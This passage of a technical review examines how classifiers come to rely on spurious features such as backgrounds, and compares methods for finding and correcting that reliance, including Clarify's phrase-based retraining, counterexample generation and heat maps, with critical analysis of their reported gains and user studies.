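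The last pattern has the strongest correlation in the table but fails the test for both models. The test used only 27 different examples of it, and the average drop of 7.4 points was similar to drops that counted as reliance on other patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of this size had only a 34% chance of detecting such an effect. They consider the result consistent with the models not using the pattern, but it would be safer to call that unproven. There is better evidence that RoBERTa doesn't rely on the three patterns that passed only for BERT, because removing them changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points.

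In film reviews, words such as "superb" and "worst" are strongly associated with the reviewer's verdict and also help express it. Ravuru and Srivastava had enough examples to test 13 such patterns, and the test did not show that BERT relied on any of them. The average change was under one point. Since each edit had to preserve the review's meaning, the rewritten text presumably still contained praise or criticism in other words. The result suggests that BERT did not depend on those particular words, but BERT may still have used praise expressed in other ways. Retraining to reduce reliance on eight of these patterns did not improve accuracy on the reviews, which was 92.1% before and 91.9% after.

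An edit can also change more than the experimenter intends. In one example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o removed the word "all" twice from the first text and replaced "neither" and "no one" in the second. This removed four patterns at once, so a change in the prediction could be due to any of them. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their figures are upper limits on the effect of each pattern. In a separate test on toxic online comments, all ten patterns passed when the edits removed several together, but interjections no longer passed for BERT when the edits removed one pattern and kept the others.

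A human reviewer checked 100 of the rewritten texts and found that the correct answer was unchanged in 94 and the pattern was gone in 98. The same approach would help with descriptions in Clarify that combine features, such as "dark backgrounds and a lot of trees". One edited copy of a picture could be brighter but keep the trees, while another could stay dark but have the trees removed.

### Asking people to judge generated counterexamples

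An intervention starts with a feature that someone already suspects. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) start with a change in the classifier's answer instead, in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintentional cues. A program alters a picture until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the alteration changed the feature that defines the class.

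For example, a classifier may label a picture of a woman as "blond". The program alters the picture until the label becomes "not blond", but the result shows a man whose hair is still blond. This suggests that the classifier relies on gender. The program then adds the new picture to the training data with the correct label, "blond", and retrains the classifier. The teacher needs to know what blond hair looks like, but does not need to understand machine learning or put the problem into words.

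This could be especially useful in specialist subjects. One of Bender and colleagues' datasets contains 1,507 microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries. A follicle counts as "primordial" or "growing" according to the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are usually also larger. A program that used only size would be right about 82% of the time. The first generated pictures changed the size of the follicle but not the cells, so a biologist could see that the classifier was using the wrong feature. After retraining, the generated pictures changed the cells.

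Bender and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and misleading feature, then averaged the results:

| Task | Misleading feature | Original accuracy | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or serious face | A copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond or other hair | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% |
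| Cancer in a tissue sample | Differences between hospitals' slides | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% |

The gains are large, but most of the experiments used an automatic teacher, a second model trained on data without the artificial correlation. It therefore had information that a developer would not normally have. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the squares, with a weaker correlation and a single round of retraining. The human's judgments improved the classifier, though less than the automatic teacher's did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance, so the improvement came from correct judgments and not just from extra pictures. Almost anyone can tell whether a square has become brighter, so the experiment provides little information about how well people would judge faces or tissue samples.

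Bender and colleagues consider human teachers impractical when a task needs feedback on thousands of images. A smaller test may be enough once someone has suggested a phrase. A program could edit a few dozen images to remove the described feature, and the person would only have to confirm that each edit left the class unchanged.

The method also depends heavily on the program that generates the pictures. When Bender and colleagues tried three other generators on the cancer task, none raised accuracy above the original 55.3%, and two lowered it. On the squares, two of the three made no difference. If a person finds nothing suspicious in the generated pictures, the classifier may still have a misconception that the generator didn't reveal.

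## Retraining the model on what people wrote

Someone who has found a phrase that separates the errors well can use it to correct the model, preferably after checking that the model relies on the feature the phrase names. Clarify retrains part of the model on the same pictures, with no new labels, but changes the quantity that training minimises.

### From a phrase to a new last layer

A correction consists of a class, a phrase and a similarity threshold, such as "waterbird", "forest" and 0.25. Lee and colleagues apply it in four steps:

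1. The program computes the CLIP similarity between the phrase and every training picture of the class.
2. It puts the pictures above the threshold in one subset, D₁, and the rest in another, D₂.
3. During training, it computes the average loss, or penalty, on each subset.
4. It adjusts the last layer of the model to reduce whichever average is larger.

The quantity to minimise is therefore

max( L(f, D₁), L(f, D₂) )

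where L(f, D) is the average loss of the model f on the subset D. Suppose 90% of the waterbirds do not match "forest" and have an average loss of 0.2, while the other 10% match it and have an average loss of 1.1. Ordinary training minimises the average over all of them, which is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.29. Clarify's objective is 1.1.

Now suppose a change to the last layer makes the model respond more to the bird and less to the background. The loss on the larger subset rises to 0.4, and the loss on the forest pictures falls to 0.5. The ordinary average worsens from 0.29 to 0.41, so ordinary training would not make this change. But Clarify's objective improves from 1.1 to 0.5.

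Matching errors weaken the correction. If CLIP put three water pictures in the forest subset for every real forest picture, that subset's average loss would be (1.1 + 3 × 0.2)/4, or about 0.43. Training would still concentrate on the right subset, but three quarters of its pictures would be ones the model already handles well. If the phrase were meaningless, the two subsets would have about the same loss, and the objective would not specifically help the model with birds among trees.

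Retraining only the last layer is quick because the CLIP vectors it works on stay the same. But the last layer can only use information those vectors already contain.

The formula covers only the class being corrected. A model trained on waterbirds alone could get a low loss by labelling every picture "waterbird", so the training has to include landbirds too. The weight given to each class can greatly affect the results, as the trial shows.

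### The user trial

Lee and colleagues recruited their 26 English-speaking participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies. Participants had to be in the United States, have some programming experience, and have more than 50 earlier submissions on the site with an approval rate of at least 95%. They were therefore more practised at online studies than the general public.

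After a short tutorial, they spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset, with a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes. The researchers then retrained a model on every phrase. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the smaller of the two CLIP models they used:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only, no training | 36.6 | 92.2 | 74.0 | 81.9 |
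| Ordinary training | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Class-balanced training | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Worst-class training | 55.9 | 95.8 | 56.9 | 94.1 |
| Clarify, mean of participants | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| Clarify, phrases by the researchers | 75.7 | 83.8 | 89.1 | 92.1 |
| DFR, with group labels | 78.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
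| Group DRO, with group labels | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

In the first row, CLIP simply picks the class name that best matches the picture. Class-balanced training gives both classes equal weight, and worst-class training concentrates on whichever class has the higher loss. The last two methods need to know which group each picture belongs to, such as "waterbird on land". DFR retrains the last layer on data balanced across the groups. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced, minimises the largest loss among the groups, much as Clarify does with its two subsets. (The paper's text gives 83.6 and 88.9 for the two CelebA figures that its table lists as 83.7 and 88.8.)

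On Waterbirds, the participants' mean was 6.4 points above ordinary training. The standard deviation across the 26 participants was 9.0 points, so the standard error of the mean was 9.0/√26, or about 1.8 points. The gain was therefore about 3.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part. But individual results varied a lot. If they followed a bell curve, about a quarter of them would be below the 63.4% from ordinary training.

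The results on CelebA look much better. The mean is far above the means for all three kinds of training that use only class labels, and the standard deviation was only 3.1 points. It isn't clear, though, how much of that improvement came from what people wrote.

### Which of a person's phrases counts

Most participants entered several phrases, and the means above count only each person's best one, the phrase whose retrained model had the highest worst-group accuracy. A real user couldn't choose this way, because computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels. Clarify itself picks the phrase with the highest error score, and the published means do not show how well people would have done under that rule. The means are presumably somewhat higher than what a new user would get.

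The two rules often pick different phrases. On CelebA, "men" had the highest error score for at least eight people, but that exact phrase produced the best retrained model for only two. Other people's best models came from phrases such as "pink", "smiles" and "white backgrounds", which hardly explain why a model fails to recognise blond men.

The gain may come from retraining giving the whole blond class more weight, regardless of the phrase. Balancing the classes without a phrase had already raised worst-group accuracy from 31.1% to 65.8%. Extra weight on the class would also explain why participants' results varied little, although their phrases varied far more. Class weighting would explain the entire gain only if some other weighting could reach 83.7%.

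The researchers could settle much of this by splitting the blond class at random as a control, retraining on the two halves, and measuring how far the worst-group accuracy rises. Bender and colleagues used a random teacher for the same purpose. Clarify's published comparisons have no random split, so the CelebA result shows that the whole procedure works, but not how much the descriptions add.

A developer who wants to choose between several phrases may find it practical to label a few hundred validation pictures by hand. Once somebody has suggested "forest", the developer can label whether each picture shows one, and 300 pictures would take about 13 minutes at the speed measured for handwritten digits. The developer could then compare the retrained models on waterbirds with and without a forest, but would need another set of labelled pictures to estimate the chosen model's accuracy fairly.

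### The cost in average accuracy

Average accuracy on Waterbirds was 96.0% with ordinary training, but retraining on what participants wrote reduced it to a mean of 84.1%. On 100 pictures that resemble the training set, that is about 16 errors instead of four. Accuracy in the worst group rose by a mean of 6.4 points, so average accuracy fell by nearly two points for each point gained in that group.

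The drop in average accuracy depended heavily on the phrase. Retraining with the best participant's phrase raised worst-group accuracy by 19.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 5.3, both better than Group DRO's gain of 17.9 and loss of 7.9. The researchers' own phrases produced a smaller gain and a larger loss than the best participant's. On CelebA, average accuracy fell by only 2.2 points.

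Some loss of accuracy is likely. If most waterbirds are on water, a model that stops using the water gives up a clue that is usually right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on where the model will be used. The uncorrected bird model would be better for sorting more photographs from the same collection, but the corrected one might be better for a nature reserve where ducks nest in woodland. Showing users both accuracies before and after retraining would let them judge this and spot any phrase that did more harm than good.

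### What the 17.1% gain is measured against

The abstract of Lee and colleagues states that worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 17.1% on the two datasets. An earlier workshop paper from 2023 by Lee, Lam and colleagues, in *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, put the average gain at 7.3%. Neither abstract names the baseline. The choice matters, as the published accuracies show:

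| Baseline | Gain on Waterbirds | Gain on CelebA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.4 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Worst-class training | 13.9 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| Class-balanced training | 21.2 | 17.9 | 19.6 |
| Best of these three on each dataset | 6.4 | 17.9 | 12.2 |
| Best of these three or class names only | 6.4 | 9.7 | 8.1 |

All the gains are in percentage points, and none of the averages is 17.1. The last two rows are the fairest comparisons if the developer can find out which baseline works best on each dataset, although finding that out also requires group labels. These rows suggest a gain of about 8 to 12 points. The gain over ordinary training on CelebA is far larger.

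The baseline for ordinary training also varies. Lee and colleagues got 63.4% for the worst group of Waterbirds when they ran ordinary training themselves, but they also list an earlier result of 7.9% for the same CLIP model. Clarify's gain over that earlier result would be almost 62 points.

The paper also reports that Clarify's advantage over its baselines was statistically significant on both datasets. The tests used the same best phrase per person, chosen with group labels, so they don't correct for the advantage this choice gives Clarify. The baselines also included CLIP without any training, which is a weak competitor on Waterbirds.

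### Comparison with methods that use more labels

Group DRO, which uses group labels, still did better than retraining with a typical participant's phrase. On the worst group, it was 11.5 points ahead of the participants' mean on Waterbirds and 5.5 points ahead on CelebA. The best participant's phrase did slightly better than Group DRO on Waterbirds, but it was selected as the best of all the phrases that 26 people wrote.

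Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Label Efficient Group Robustness via Out of Distribution Concept Curation*, point out that existing methods assume reliable labels for the spurious feature in the training data, the validation data or both, and that a model may be biased towards something nobody has labelled. At the speed measured for digits, labelling the backgrounds in Waterbirds would take a morning, and labelling gender throughout CelebA's training set would take about 120 hours. A morning's work seems worthwhile for a gain of 11.5 points on Waterbirds, but 120 hours may not be worthwhile for 5.5 points on CelebA.

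The two approaches can also work together. Group-label methods assume that the developer already knows which feature to label. A developer who doesn't could find it from the phrases people write in Clarify, then correct the model with labelled pictures.

An extended table in the paper includes a stronger competitor, the contrastive adapter, which is a small trainable network added to the fixed CLIP model. It uses class labels but no group labels. With the smaller CLIP model, its worst-group accuracy was 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, higher than even the best participant's on both. With the larger one, it did better than the researchers' phrases on Waterbirds but worse on CelebA. So the claim that Clarify outperforms methods using only class labels holds for the main comparison, where every method trains just the last layer, but not for the extended one. However, the adapter doesn't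 show users what was wrong with the model, which may matter as much to them as the extra accuracy.

The larger CLIP model also changes the picture for Waterbirds:

| Method, larger CLIP model | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.5 | 97.4 | 25.7 | 94.6 |
| Class-balanced training | 71.1 | 97.2 | 63.7 | 92.6 |
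| Clarify, phrases by the researchers | 81.8 | 96.8 | 88.8 | 90.9 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 88.5 | 92.7 | 88.1 | 91.1 |

With the larger model, the researchers' phrases raised accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds by just 2.3 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points, because better vectors had already removed much of the problem. On CelebA the problem was as bad as before, and Clarify did slightly better than Group DRO. So a larger model does not reliably make correction unnecessary, at least among these two models from before 2025. The researchers did not report results for the participants' phrases with the larger model.

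### The ImageNet case

Lee and colleagues also retrained the last layer of the larger CLIP model using the phrases they had written themselves for 31 ImageNet classes. Average accuracy on the parts of the classes that matched the phrases, which they call minority splits, rose from 21.1% to 28.7%. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

This is the best evidence that the retraining can handle a large dataset with many corrections at once. It provides no evidence about non-experts, because the annotators had designed the system. The improved model still got more than 70% of the hard pictures wrong.

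These percentages represent small numbers of pictures. With 50 validation pictures per class, the hard part of a class might contain about 15. A gain of 7.6 points is then roughly one more correct picture per class, or about 35 over all 31 classes. If the overall figure covers all 50,000 validation pictures, a fall of 0.2 points is about 100 more errors. Retraining would then have caused more errors elsewhere than it removed from the hard pictures, which could still be worthwhile if the hard pictures matter more.

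Using 21.1% as the baseline is also a problem because the researchers looked for phrases that picked out the model's errors on the validation set, then measured the improvement on the same set. Some of those errors were probably near misses. A second model with the same overall accuracy would get a few of them right and make new mistakes elsewhere, so it would score above 21.1% on these pictures even without any correction. Retraining on phrases generated automatically by Bias-to-Text brought no gain, which suggests that this effect doesn't explain the whole improvement. But the model was already 45.2% accurate on the pictures those phrases picked out, so there was less room for the effect.

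In the earlier check on ImageNet-V2, the uncorrected model did worse on the hard part of 25 of the 31 classes. Testing the corrected model on the same pictures would show how much of the 7.6 points carries over to new pictures.

Even if retraining produced a gain that carried over, a separate test would still be needed to show that the model had been relying on the described feature. Giving more weight to sliding doors on cars should help both if the car misleads the model and if the model has seen too few car doors.

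### Marking concepts instead of writing phrases

In some later methods, people recognise a fault instead of describing it. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses models that first score each picture on a list of concepts, such as "beach" or "long beak", and then compute the class from those scores. A person marks the concepts on the list that the model should not use.

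Deleting the marked concepts is not enough, for two reasons. Other concepts may carry the same information, as "sand" might for "beach". And a model that depended heavily on the deleted concepts may have learned little else. The researchers' method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model. It builds a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, so that they no longer go with the marked concepts. It then trains a small program to estimate the probability η that a given combination of label and concept scores comes from the shuffled copy. Each training picture gets the weight

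u = η / (1 − η)

A combination that is rare in the real data but common after shuffling gets a large weight. If the program estimated η perfectly and the marked concept was the background, the Waterbirds training set would get these weights:

| Group | Training images | Weight of each image | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.18 | 953 |
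| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.73 | 825 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |

After weighting, 74% of the landbirds and 74% of the waterbirds are on land, so the background no longer helps to tell them apart. The method can use the concept scores directly, so it needs no threshold, whereas Clarify has to decide whether each picture matches.

The table also shows a weakness of reweighting. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts 54 times as much as a waterbird on water, so the result depends heavily on a few pictures. Enouen and Galhotra reduce this problem by altering some of the common pictures, for instance combining a waterbird on water with an image of bamboo. Across several datasets and two kinds of model, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original model.

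Choosing from a list should be easier than finding the right words, but the list must contain the faulty concept, and the model must have this structure. CBDebug also removes a concept from the whole task. That would be a problem on ImageNet, where a car is misleading for "sliding door" but essential for "minivan". Clarify avoids this problem because its corrections apply to one class at a time.

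*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) automates the search. It looks for words that make an image generator produce pictures to which the classifier responds strongly, and a language model then describes what those pictures have in common. This requires no training pictures or labels. The researchers also used *DEXTER* to find groups of pictures on which the classifier does poorly and to reduce bias on Waterbirds and CelebA, so it automates much of Clarify's procedure.

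### Correcting a model from one cleaned picture

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct a model using pictures instead of words. The method takes a picture that contains the misleading feature and a copy with that feature removed, such as a skin photograph with and without a coloured patch. It then edits the model to process the first picture in much the same way as the second.

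The method treats a layer of the model as a table of numbers W that turns an input k into an output v = Wk. Let k* be the layer's input for the picture with the patch, and v* its output for the cleaned copy. The edit is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The vector Λ is chosen to bring W′k* close to v*. The matrix C summarises the inputs that the layer already handles and is meant to keep the edit from disturbing them. Earlier methods usually edited the last feature layer, but the researchers found that the best layer to edit varies. Their program estimates it by tracking how the model's output changes as the first picture gradually turns into the second.

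In experiments on spurious features and deliberately planted faults, the edit worked with as few as one cleaned picture. It could suit cases that CLIP handles badly, such as a metal token in an X-ray, because the user only has to erase the token. It might also reuse the edited pictures from a test of reliance. But a background such as a forest is harder to clean than a patch, because something has to replace it, and one example can't represent every forest.

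### Spoken and written corrections for newer models

Models that accept text as input can sometimes use a correction without retraining. *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions* (2025) applies this to detectors that find objects from a written description. Over three rounds, users added distinguishing features to an object's description and removed irrelevant words. They specified both what the model should look for and what it should ignore, whereas Clarify users specify only what it should ignore.

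*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback that guides a single answer from a language model from feedback that changes the model's weights. A note such as "Step 3 has an error" can improve the current answer without changing the model, whereas training on the feedback affects every later answer.

*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) shows that adding notes to a model's instructions can greatly improve its scores without retraining. A program checked the plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for 60 training problems, found the first invalid action in each faulty plan, and turned it into a note in plain English. The model then attempted 100 new problems with these notes in its instructions. When the instructions included a drawing of the grid, its scores on two measures rose from 26 to 63 and from 19 to 59.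 Without the drawing, they rose from 4 to 55 and from 0 to 53. The notes were always correct because the program knew the rules, whereas people's descriptions of a model's errors are much less reliable.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) instead trains the model on the comments themselves. The usual approach first reduces each comment to a number, which loses the reason behind it. The new method trains a model to produce answers that fit a given comment, first on stored examples and then on new answers with new feedback. Clarify loses information in a similar way, because it uses a description like "dark backgrounds and a lot of trees" only to divide the pictures into two groups.

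Wrong feedback is a risk with all of these methods. Tayal and colleagues note that stored lessons can pass on mistakes, and that a model's criticism of its own work is least useful when the critic has the same blind spots. A person can delete a bad note from a model's instructions, but a bad correction to its internal numbers is harder to notice and affects all later predictions. With Clarify, a bad correction is fairly easy to undo because only the model's last layer changes. A developer can keep the old layer, test both versions on pictures that weren't used to write or choose the phrase, and restore the old layer if the new one does worse.

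## Choosing between contrast, heat maps and similar examples

A contrast display is one of several ways to show people what a model relies on. A heat map colours the parts of a single input that most affected the output. A page of similar examples shows the input next to training pictures that the model treats as similar. Other displays show pictures that produce a high value for one number inside the network, or altered copies of a picture that change the model's answer. Researchers have tested most of these displays on people, but with different tasks. Some asked people what the model was using, while others asked whether a label was right or what the model would output next. A display may help with one task but not another, so scores are comparable only within a study.

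### How a heat map works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a program that can produce a heat map for any classifier. Suppose a classifier labels a husky as "wolf":

1. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
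4. It fits a simple formula that predicts this probability by adding up one weight for each visible patch. Copies close to the original count most.
5. It highlights the patches with the largest positive weights.

If a picture has only two patches, the dog and the snow, the model might give "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.8 with the dog greyed out, 0.2 with the snow greyed out and 0.1 with both greyed out. LIME then gives the snow a weight of 0.7 and the dog 0.1, so it highlights the snow. Greying out a patch is a crude version of the edits that test for reliance, so the map shows more than correlations. But pictures with greyed-out patches are unlike the training data. The weights also apply only to that one picture.

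### Finding the snow behind the wolves

To test whether heat maps help people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training pictures had snow behind them, and none of the huskies did. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The viewers were 27 graduate students and professors in machine learning and its applications. They first saw ten predictions without heat maps. Eight were correct, and the other two mislabelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At this point, 12 of the 27 said the classifier might be using the snow or background, and ten trusted the classifier. After they saw the same pictures with heat maps, 25 mentioned the snow and three still trusted the classifier.

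The improvement is large, but everyone saw the heat maps second, so some people might have noticed the snow on a second look even without them. The result is also weak evidence about non-experts, since these viewers already knew what a spurious correlation was.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) addressed both problems. They repeated the test with 242 crowd workers, each of whom saw only one kind of display. In each of three rounds, people studied five pictures with the model's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new pictures shown without heat maps. The model was wrong on half the pictures, so someone who always named the correct animal would predict the model's label about half the time.

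By the third round, people who had seen only the labels predicted the model's output correctly 63% of the time. Those who had also seen heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's internal numbers, scored 84%. Three of the six heat-map methods improved scores significantly. People shown a map unrelated to the model scored 61%, so the improvement did not come just from looking harder because there was something extra on the screen.

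The 63% is also relevant to contrast displays. Those people had seen 15 predictions, about half of them wrong, and most had evidently not worked out the role of the snow. But the pictures were not sorted by true class and outcome. A contrast display would have put huskies on snow on one side and huskies on grass on the other, which should make the pattern much easier to see.

Highlighting has a further advantage for text because a highlighted word is already a description. Ribeiro and colleagues showed this with a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism". It was 94% accurate on messages from the same collection but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. One reason was the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of those about atheism.

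Crowd workers with no machine-learning expertise looked at ten messages with the influential words highlighted and marked words to delete. The researchers retrained the classifier and passed it to new workers, for three rounds. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, and the classifier's accuracy on the web pages improved. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on data from this collection and never noticed the problem. Highlighted words may therefore work better than a plain page of errors when the texts are long.

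### Why a location is often not enough

Heat maps can also make people worse at understanding errors. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed crowd workers a picture that an ImageNet classifier had misclassified, along with the correct label, and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong answer from five options. Some workers also saw five heat maps, made by three methods.

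In the first experiment, workers with heat maps were right 73% of the time, compared with 81% for those without. But the two conditions used different pictures, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 pictures for two separate sets of workers, and accuracy was 63% with heat maps and 73% without. The harm depended on the kind of error:

| Likely cause of the error | Pictures | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
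|---|---|---|---|
| The object looks like another class | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The model responded to only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The picture contains several objects | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The model relied on the background or scene | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The true label may be wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Only the drops for similar-looking objects and for backgrounds were statistically significant. The background errors are the closest to the misconceptions in this report, such as a bathroom labelled "shower curtain" when no curtain is visible, but there were only 18 background errors.

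Shen and Huang suggest that the heat maps may be inaccurate, hard to read or especially poor where the classifier fails. Showing five at once may also have confused people. Each worker judged only one error at a time, so nobody could look for a feature that recurred across errors, which is what made the snow stand out in the husky experiments.

Colin and colleagues also found that none of the six heat map methods helped people predict whether a model would label an image as a kit fox or a red fox. They attribute this to heat maps showing where the model's evidence is but not what it is. If the map highlights a fox's ears, the model could be using their size, shape or colour. Across their experiments, the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

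Some features have no specific location. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses three artificial shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a background associated with the class, and a colour cast over the whole picture. A heat map can pick out the square, and often the background. But the colour cast also covers the object, so a map centred on the object would look reassuring even if the model relied entirely on the tint. A viewer who compares many pictures has a better chance of noticing that the misclassified ones are all bluish.

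It also helps if the viewer already suspects the signal, which is easy with snow because it is visible and familiar. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) focuses on signals the user does not know about beforehand, and cites an assessment in which heat maps were ineffective for artifacts that people cannot see.

### Similar examples

A nearest-example display shows the training pictures most similar to the new one, judged by comparing the lists of numbers that the classifier computes for each picture. If the classifier labels a bird "lorikeet", for instance, the viewer sees the three most similar training lorikeets. Lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern, so if the new bird lacks it, the label is probably wrong.

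Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared this display with heat maps. Their 320 lay participants saw a picture with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. A third of the pictures contained tiny deliberate changes that fooled the classifier. These are the average accuracies:

| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
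|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map from a second method, Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar examples were significantly better than Grad-CAM, whose maps were about as useful as maps made without the classifier. In a small test, 11 machine-learning researchers also did better with similar examples (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%). On dog breeds, however, similar examples were significantly worse than no explanation. The nearest pictures often showed a breed that a lay person could not tell from the true one, which made a wrong label look right. People with similar examples did better on unaltered dog photographs in their usual mix of easy and hard cases. They were right 82.9%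 of the time, slightly more often than an automatic rule based on the classifier's confidence (81.1%).

*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) also found that familiarity with the subject mattered. In the study, 96 English speakers saw a classifier's labels for handwritten digits, each with three similar training examples. Participants recognised 77% of the errors on ordinary digits but only 43% on digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. They still rated the examples' helpfulness 3.7 out of 5 on average for the Kannada errors, so people's ratings are a poor guide to whether a display works.

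Everyone in that study saw examples, so it does not show whether the examples helped or hurt. Ford and Keane cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw similar examples judged errors to be less wrong than people who did not. A contrast display partly avoids this problem because the true labels already separate errors from correct predictions, but the viewer still needs to know the subject.

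Accepting or rejecting a label is also easier than naming a misconception. If a bird classifier relies on water and labels a landbird as a waterbird, the nearest training pictures will probably be waterbirds on water. A careful viewer might notice that these pictures share only the water with the misclassified one, but someone less careful might conclude that the label is reasonable.

A clearer contrast between the training examples could help. In *AIDE* (2024), Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues choose training examples by their influence, an estimate of how much the model's error on a picture would change if one example were removed from training. They sort these examples into four groups by whether each supports or opposes the prediction and whether it has the predicted label. In one example, a model labelled a photograph of a fish as a dog. The supporting pictures of dogs all contained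 people, while the supporting pictures of fish did not. The researchers concluded that the model associated people with dogs, then found other misclassified photographs of fish with people in them. They also asked 33 volunteers of mixed expertise to rate how clear and useful the display seemed, but did not ask them about finding a misconception.

### Sorted predictions and altered pictures

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) is the closest test of a contrast display. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, which differ in leg position. In the training data, colour and block shape were also correlated with the type of animal. They changed one property at a time to check how much the classifier used each.

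Their simplest display was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other. A second display showed altered copies of a picture that gradually changed the classifier's answer. A third showed concepts, meaning regions that the program highlighted because they activated the same internal pattern. After training videos, lay participants marked each of five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. The table gives the share of correct answers from the 192 people whose responses the researchers kept:

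| Property | Classifier relies on it | Sorted grid | Altered copies | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | Yes | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | No | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | | 81% | 85% | 32% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted region could not show which of them mattered. The grid did about as well overall as the altered copies, which take far more work to produce. The altered copies were better for colour but worse for the background, because they also changed it slightly and some viewers took that as a clue.

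Many people who missed the colour bias expected every picture to fit the pattern. One person ruled out colour because both animals came in both colours. The word "often" in Clarify's sentence may help such people expect exceptions.

Unlike a contrast display, the grid mixes both true classes and doesn't separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. Colour affected the classifier mainly when the leg position was ambiguous, which is also when most errors should occur. Comparing correct and incorrect predictions for one animal might therefore make colour's effect easier to see. But the classifier was 96.7% accurate, so 50 random pictures would contain only one or two errors, and a developer would have to deliberately select more.

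### Misconceptions that cause no errors

If every waterbird in the validation set is on water, a classifier can rely on water without making a single error that reveals it. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for such features without using errors at all. They took a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, which tends to make its internal features easier for people to interpret. Just before the output, this network computes 2,048 numbers, each of which often responds to a recognisable thing such as wires or the ground. For class i and internal feature j, the importance is

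importance = (average value of feature j on pictures labelled i by the network) × (weight of feature j for class i)

For example, a feature with an average value of 2 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the class's score. Singla and Feizi took the five most important features for each of 232 ImageNet classes, 1,160 in total. Five crowd workers per feature saw the five pictures that activated it most, along with heat maps and copies that exaggerated the feature. The workers decided whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background.

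The majority placed 160 features outside the main object, so Singla and Feizi counted these as spurious. At least one appeared in 93 of the 232 classes. That share may not hold for ImageNet as a whole, because the researchers favoured classes with very high or very low accuracy.

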